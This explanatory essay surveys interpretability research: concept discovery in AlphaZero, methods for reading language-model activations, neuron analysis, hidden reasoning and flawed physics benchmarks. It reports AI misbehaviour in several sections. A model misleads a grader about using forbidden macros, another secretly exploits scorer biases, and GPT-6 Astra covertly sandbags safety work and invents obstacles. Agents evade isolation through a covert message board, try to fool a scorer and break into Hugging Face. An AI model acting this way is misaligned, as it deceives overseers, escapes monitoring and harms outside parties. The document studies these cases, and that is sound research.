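Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without deciding in advance what they should be. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. At each position, the researchers compared the line of play that it preferred with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers v, of the same length as the activations, that satisfied

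v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the list of activations along the better line and z⁻ along the worse one. As before, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If a v like this exists, the better line scores higher on v throughout, so v may measure something that AlphaZero is trying to increase. The method preferred lists with few entries other than zero, to keep out irrelevant information. It could also look for things that AlphaZero avoids, by reversing the inequality.

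To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then put the candidate concepts through two filters. The first kept concepts that another player could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on the concept improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

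The second filter was meant to keep only concepts that were new to people. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted from each set a list of basic patterns, u₁, u₂ and so on, from which one can build up the activations. They scored each concept by

min |v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)|² − min |v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)|²,

where the minima are over the multipliers β and γ. A positive score means that AlphaZero's patterns reproduce v more accurately than the same number of human ones. The researchers required a positive score for every number of patterns they tried, and this removed another 27.1% of the concepts. Altogether, fewer than two in a hundred candidates survived. The filter compares games, though, not what players know. Grandmasters could understand an idea perfectly well and seldom have occasion to play it.

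Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
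|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the percentage beside it matches 7 of 16.) Together, their correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In a puzzle illustrating one of AlphaZero's concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. Some moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, because the pawn's advance had weakened the shelter around Black's king. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of its four puzzles right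 before studying it and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle on the same concept, he called one of AlphaZero's moves useful and the plan that followed "not natural".

These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if eight concepts improved, three stayed level and two declined, the usual calculation across the 13 concepts gives at least 0.3. The gain would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

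Another explanation for the gain is that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for odd, slow plans in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already search for such moves. They could have tested this explanation by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as they did with the student network.

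Even if the players did learn the concepts, the experiment gives little evidence about whether AlphaZero has other concepts that nobody could learn. In an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) conclude that the program's additional knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That may be true of the concepts they taught, but they had discarded everything that a weaker network failed to pick up from a few examples. Some of what they discarded could have been noise, but some could have been concepts that were too difficult.

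The researchers also found the concepts hard to define. They describe the one with the provoked pawn as improving the placement of one's pieces by exploiting weaknesses, but say it is unclear exactly what its two example puzzles have in common. The grandmaster seems to have learned to apply part of an idea that nobody can yet define, much as people learn to recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to say how.

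### The search for xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues are interested in something further from human thought than any of these examples. They write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that researchers can adequately relate to human concepts. The xeno-representations are whatever is left over,

X = M \ H.

The counting argument does not show that X contains anything, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate:

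1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly, across a defined range of inputs.
2. Changing it changes the model's later computation or its behaviour.
3. Attempts to describe what it represents give weak or inconsistent answers, even though the structure itself stays the same.

The second criterion applies the signal-swapping test to an internal state instead of a message. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing each change with a random change of the same size, because disturbing any part of a network can disrupt its output. They also point out that passing the test shows only that the model uses a representation, not that the representation is alien.

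All the xeno-representations in their paper are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that seems about to resolve but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. People might call this "a broken expectation", but the model could be tracking something more exact. Another, the "echoid", makes distant words in a text more likely to share a letter. According to the paper, people could describe it completely, so it is hard to see why it belongs in X. The example suggests that "no adequate human concept" sometimes means only that nobody has needed a word for something. As Pierucci and colleagues note, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can easily see the difference.

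The definition also leaves it unclear whether people must lack the concept today or be unable ever to acquire it. If lacking it today is enough, the chess concepts may have qualified until the grandmasters studied them, and scientists add concepts to H all the time. The three criteria cannot establish that people could never acquire a concept, because something nobody has described yet may still be describable. For example, the networks that multiplied on a clock would probably have met all three criteria until someone analysed them with the right transform.

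Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers have found few strange concepts inside models because of how they search. Many methods need a human label to start with. To find out whether a model represents deception, for example, researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive text and look for activations that separate them. Even methods that start without labels usually count a result as a success if someone can name it afterwards. Such searches can miss concepts that people lack, so finding few of them doesn't show that models have few.

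Work on AlphaZero gives this argument some support. McGrath and colleagues searched for human concepts and found many, while Schut and colleagues searched the same program without labels and found ideas that surprised world champions. But Schut and colleagues also filtered their results for novelty, which biased their search towards unfamiliar concepts, and neither study shows what share of the program's concepts is unfamiliar. Nor does the fact that a method would overlook strange concepts show that any exist.

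Sceptics can also offer more ordinary explanations for a feature that nobody can describe. It might be noise, which researchers should usually be able to check by repeating the measurement on new data and comparing the effect with that of random changes. It might also be a mixture of several features. Networks can store more features than they have numbers in a layer by letting the features overlap, so a single direction may combine, say, legal language, the colour red and the ends of lists. Researchers can test for this by separating the parts and checking whether they produce the same effects when recombined. However, separation methods can be misleading. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which a popular method produced features that were easy to interpret but had little influence on what the model computed.

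The remaining possibility is that people could understand the feature but do not yet. This is much harder to rule out, and it seems the best default. Researchers have worked out very few networks as thoroughly as the one that adds, and Nanda and colleagues say that even this took a lot of manual work. If many capable people with good tools tried to describe a feature for ten years and failed, that would be far stronger evidence that people cannot understand it than a single automated labelling program failing to name it.

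In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to detect a missing concept by the apparent contradictions it causes among familiar ones. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who goes down towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

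The mathematical test uses only signs. Suppose that a model's internal measure of how two known concepts are related is Z, and that their relations to some unnamed internal feature are S₁ and S₂. There is a contradiction, which Parisini and colleagues call frustration, if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂).

In the example, Z is negative because the two distances have opposing effects. Depth reduces both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are both negative and their product is positive. The researchers ran 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one. Their measure was significantly higher for the round Earth, where depth matters, but only when they weighted the model's features by their relevance to its task. They could not distinguish the two worlds with a plain geometric comparison.

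This is a promising way to search, because it can identify a gap without specifying what should fill it. In this demonstration, however, the researchers withheld a concept that people already have, so its success shows that the method can recover something familiar. It is much less certain whether the method would find something that nobody has thought of, or whether anyone could interpret the result.

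### Would different models share the same concepts?

If separately trained models arrived at the same internal concepts, an unexplained feature in one of them would be less likely to be an accident. Pierucci and colleagues summarise a dispute about whether models converge in this way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they approach a shared statistical picture of reality, even if they train on different tasks or kinds of data. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić adjusted the standard measures of similarity for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall agreement. They still found that models agree about which items are close to each other, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

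The evidence from clock arithmetic is also mixed. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network trained to answer sums with pictures also used repeating waves and the trigonometric identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Simpler networks used about half as many frequencies as the clock had hours, while transformers used far fewer.

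Different models could all converge on a concept that has never been useful to people, because models share pressures that people do not, such as the need to predict billions of words or to sort pictures pixel by pixel. Convergence would make alien concepts less likely if the world itself pushed every capable learner towards the same distinctions, since people would presumably have learned those distinctions too.

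The invisible image features seem to be concepts that networks use and people lack. An adversarial picture made to fool one network often fools others that have a different design and were trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because the networks have learned similar fragile features. They trained networks of five designs on pictures altered to fool one particular network. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also the ones that its adversarial examples fooled most often. So several networks can learn the same pattern even though no person can see it. Comparing the networks does not make the pattern easier to describe, but if someone works out what it is in one network, the explanation may well hold for the others.

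## How much of a model's inner state can be put into words?

Researchers who look for unfamiliar concepts one at a time cannot tell how many they have missed. They could instead take everything a model represents at a given point and measure how much of it a description covers. Recent estimates range from under 10% to about 90%, mainly because researchers have measured different things. Some measure variation in the activations, and others count how many of a network's units have a function that people can name. Even a description that covers most of what a researcher measures can leave out the part that matters.

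### From an activation to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models at Anthropic to describe activations in English. The method starts with three copies of one model:

1. The target, which never changes, reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one word, usually about two thirds of the way through the network's layers.
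2. The verbaliser receives that activation in place of a word in its instructions, and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor, a shortened copy, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, the average error is

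L = E|h − R(z)|²,

and the score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E|h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Someone who always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because its input has never included an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training it to imitate summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. These summaries were guesses, based on the text itself, about what a language model would be using to predict the next word. This training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Training the verbaliser and reconstructor together then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

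Because the formula squares the errors, a reconstruction that scores 0.7 is still typically about 55% as far from the original as the average activation is (√0.3 ≈ 0.55), so the score does not mean that people can read 70% of a model's thoughts. A higher score also doesn't always go with a more useful description. The verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than those for two smaller models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions revealed things the researchers already knew. Differences between the models make that comparison hard to interpret. Within each model, the descriptions did become more informative as the score rose, but sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6's results on one test went from 83% to 86%.

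### What the descriptions revealed

The method has helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the question contained any plausible hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language.

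In another case, the instructions for a training task forbade macros, but Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

The descriptions also contained signs that models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test that checked for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers rewrote eleven sets of test questions to sound more like real requests. The signs became less common or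 stayed level in every set, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These percentages are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test. The researchers sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the description of any one of those words did, so a different sample size would have changed the figure. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model wrote that it was being tested. Even the descriptions of words right next to such a remark did not reflect it.

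In a harder trial, an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The model had learned from invented documents that the automated scorers used in training had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and had then learned to exploit those biases secretly. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors that could read the descriptions found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

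The descriptions also contain false claims. One wrongly stated that a prompt about a poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Researchers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they have no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

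### Could the two models share a private code?

The verbaliser and the reconstructor resemble the sender and receiver in a signalling game, and the reconstruction score does not depend on what their words mean in English. They are even closer to the two networks that hid details of photographs in street maps, which also had to preserve information through a round trip. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code in their current models too. So far, training on the summaries first and penalising the verbaliser for drifting from its initial style have kept the text readable, although the writing gets worse as training continues.

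Readable text can still carry a code, so the researchers altered the descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction score fell. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French lowered the score only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. The score should have fallen much more if the information had been in the exact words or their order. Rewriting the text to make it coherent and condensing it to two or three sentences lowered the score more, but both remove content as well as wording, so the researchers do not regard these larger drops as clear evidence of a code.

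These checks make a code based on wording unlikely, but they are weaker against a code based on content. For example, the verbaliser might have learned to mention a white jacket whenever the activation had some property with no English name. A French translation would still mention the jacket, and the reconstructor could still use it. The coherence rewrite might remove the jacket, but that test's result is ambiguous.

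In another experiment, the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The results were noisy, but they are what one would expect if the descriptions were roughly right and the reconstructor used their ordinary meaning.

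The best evidence that a description's ordinary meaning matters comes from editing the description. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tended to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

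In a second experiment, the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, the model gave an even one. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and the resulting change to the activation made odd answers much more likely. Swapping "reward" and "penalty" would probably not have had this effect if the words had been arbitrary symbols in a private code.

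### Words the model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper from 2026, introduces a cheaper method that doesn't need a second model to write descriptions. Suppose the researchers nudge one number in an activation. This slightly changes the activations in the network's last layer, at the same word and at later ones, and those determine which words the model produces. A table of all these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

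J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is the activation in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and pass the result through the model's own output stage, which gives a score to every item in the vocabulary. The outcome is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce at some point. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

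For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

The J-space is the part of an activation that one can build by adding a few of these word directions. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance. But variance is a poor guide to importance. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped one concept for another using only one of the parts. In the first test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport,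 and name it. The second test used two-step questions like the one about the spider.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest words | New concept changes the answer as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the first test and about 10% to 15% in the second. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space, so most of that 28% also depended on the J-space.

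Much of what lies outside the J-space is grammar and bookkeeping, and the model can do a lot with it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Before the swap, "Spanish" had appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks. A readable label can therefore be correct and still play little or no part in what the model is doing, and someone who saw only the list of words could not tell.

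A model can also use information that does not appear as words in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. After they replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, it answered 65.

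People can nevertheless describe a line length easily. The J-space measures only what a model is disposed to put into words, so not all of the variance outside it (90% or more of the total) reflects thought that people couldn't describe.

The lens also misses some things that the model could put into words. It works with single vocabulary items, so "prompt injection" (slipping a model instructions through material it reads) shows up as two separate words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Even in later layers, the researchers sometimes cannot make sense of the top words and do not know whether they are noise, concepts with no one-word name, or content they are failing to recognise. An unfamiliar concept would be easy to overlook among them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, recommends the lens mainly as a source of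 hypotheses and predicts many false positives and some important omissions.

### Are individual neurons readable?

A neuron is a single unit in one of a network's layers. It computes one number and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the model's activation. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because the same neuron could respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

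Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features and a remainder:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e.

Here b is a constant, each d is the fixed direction of a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is present (usually zero), and e is whatever the features leave unexplained. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

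The variance an autoencoder misses could matter more than its size suggests. If less than a tenth of the variance can carry most of a model's ability to report what it is thinking of, an autoencoder that recovered 90% of the variance might still miss something just as important. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing trial, for example, the autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the hidden motive that led the model to add the chocolate. They had trained it on ordinary text, and autoencoders tend to learn only what appears often and directly in their training data. Features with good scores can also be misleading, because the usual summary measures often fail to separate what a network has learned from artefacts that would appear even with random weights.

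In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting networks, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

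Cammarata attributes the change to better tools, newer models and a different view of neurons that seem to do several jobs. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. He also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge could call these separate jobs.

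In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In a Llama model, one neuron promotes the word "John" in two otherwise dissimilar prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because they interpreted these contributions with the J-lens, the figure may be less informative about contributions that no single word captures. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

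A description is more convincing if it predicts something. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge model using a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the researchers also switched neurons off, then replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so neurons seem to have most of their effect when strongly active.

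The small share of neurons that remains is still a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous first post by inneratom-ai on the forum LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, for each word or piece of a word. The largest needed only 21.5%, but that was about 286,000 neurons. These results deserve less weight than those of an established group, but they point to a real difficulty. If Cammarata's proportions held for the largest Gemma, nobody would understand between about 6,000 and 11,000 of the neurons it needed for a single word.

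Nobody could read the other 275,000 or more descriptions either, and they would not explain how the neurons work together. When Nanda and colleagues studied the network that added numbers on a clock, they saw that its activations rose and fell in waves, but they still had to work out that it was adding angles.

### Reasoning without written steps

A model's written reasoning is the easiest part of its thinking to read, but, as Pachocki warned, newer models can do more without it. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. The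 UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model may therefore write down less of its reasoning because it has become more capable, even if nothing in its training rewards concealment.

Some of the reasoning a model doesn't write down can be read from inside it. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", it immediately answered 49. The top entry in the J-lens's list was first 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each point in Sonnet 4.5. This hurt its performance on school maths problems much more when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working. The J-space therefore seems to hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise write down.

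That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor models from the inside, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that the lens is sufficient for this. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, it might become automatic and bypass the J-space, as counting line lengths did.

Computation is another constraint. The natural-language method generates about 500 words or pieces of words for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply it to every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand words. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. Overseers will probably run the lens on everything and generate full descriptions only for passages where it shows something odd. They could then easily miss a plan whose central idea has no one-word name.

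## What have people missed in real systems, and what have they imagined?

In most known cases where people overlooked something important about an AI system, they could have read the evidence. Some used prompts that failed to bring out the ability, and some trusted a faulty answer key. OpenAI staff saw messages between agents that the company meant to keep apart, but did not realise how much the messages mattered. The best-known false alarms also have ordinary causes.

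### Abilities that depend on how people ask

Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that people use to bring out what a model can do. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed how much it can matter. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 17.7% of one set of school maths problems right, and 78.7% when the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step". Some similar phrases, such as "Let's think about this logically", worked almost as well, but irrelevant ones, such as "Abrakadabra!" (15.5%), did not help.

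The sentence led the model to write out its working, which it could then build on. The model could not solve the problems in one go, but someone who had tested only the bare questions would have been wrong to conclude that it could not solve them at all. Developers now train models to reason in writing, so the sentence no longer makes much difference.

The description of a task can still change the result. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research on making models more capable. The safety framing therefore lowered its measured ability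 by more than a third. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, which is understandable. The tasks were hard, even the better score was low, and 10% looks like the score of a model that is not good enough yet. Only comparing the two scores revealed the problem, and someone had to suspect that the framing mattered to make that comparison. The drop coincided with ethical doubts on the model's part. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

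### Right answers that experts marked wrong

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players rarely play at that stage. A part of the program that had learned from human games estimated that a person had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move. Commentators, including a professional player, at first wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

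A strong program's odd moves are not always good. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had not predicted. AlphaGo answered badly, then made several strange moves that were mistakes, and lost.

In Go, the final score gives some check on such judgements, though a player can win despite a bad move. In physics, experts write the answer key, and they can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. One was to work out how often axions, which are hypothetical particles, would turn into light inside a solid. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers compared numerical answers, so nobody had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. With web search and the ability to run programs, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars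 per problem.

Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original human solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

Graders still cannot simply assume the model is right, since Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible when it had no web access. Rechecking only the disagreements also misses cases where the expert and the model gave the same wrong answer. They are unlikely to reach the same wrong decimal by chance, but they could if both relied on the same faulty formula in a published paper.

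Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed six widely used physics tests, corrected the grading, and repaired or removed faulty questions. These are the average scores of GPT-5.6 Sol before and after:

| Test | Score before | Score after | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 87 of 100 |
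| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 of 100 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 82 of 100 |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |

For the first three tests, the physicists looked at 152 cases in which the grader had rejected every one of the model's attempts. They blamed the model in four cases and the question, the answer key or the grader in the other 148. One problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

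Some of the rise comes from dropping questions, so the two columns are not directly comparable. CritPt allows a fairer comparison. On 56 of its 70 questions, in their original wording, the model scored 82.6% under Ansari and colleagues' own grading. Even if it had failed the other 14, its overall score would have been 66%, about twice the published one. But Ansari and colleagues did not have CritPt's official answers and derived their own, so nobody has yet examined the questions on which the two answer keys disagree.

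### The message board at OpenAI

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in July 2026 that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know which language model the agents ran on. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the target program cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged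 more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. They soon worked out what the flags were, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, yet much of what the agents did together, including the attack, was meant to help them understand or fool it.

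Most of the messages were in compressed English. The first one on the main board, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", was an agent's request for ideas. "zz" marked an entry as a message, "PHASEONE" came from the name of the program the agent had to attack, and "ARV010841" was the bug it had to use. "NO_CONSUMER" meant that no other part of the program used the bug's output, so the bug was useless for getting the flag.

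The agents also gave ordinary words special meanings. A "poisoned" agent had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, and so expected the scorer to disqualify it. A "causal" scorer checked how an agent had got the flag. "HOLD" asked others to wait, and "VETO" forbade an action. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes an agent that proposed contacting a real person. Another agent objected that this was social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. The first agent reasoned "Clear VETO, do not email" and gave up the idea.

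New conventions spread within days. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. By 13 July some agents were signing their messages cryptographically, because others could post under their names.

The agents developed these conventions by reading and copying one another's messages, so this was not the kind of drift that turned "child" into "punk" in Lee and colleagues' translation programs. Earlier training may still have helped them find each other. According to OpenAI, the research model that did most of the work had trained during a period when agents were already using an unauthorised message board.

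One observation does suggest that the agents could read more in the messages than people could. METR noticed that they often immediately understood messages that seemed to lack necessary context. METR suggests that they shared this context implicitly, because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. Shannon's guesser could leave out most of a text because an identical twin could fill it in, and something similar may have happened here. But people who have worked together for years also write notes that outsiders can't follow. Measuring the steganographic gap by giving a different model the same messages and task notes would help show whether the agents relied on being similar models or on shared knowledge of their work.

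### Why it took so long to notice

OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had evidence of such communication weeks before the attack. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for others to find: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June staff investigating an alert from a security tool traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

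In early July, the agents used a service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI found that the agents had compromised the service, took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. But the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for handling incidents. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

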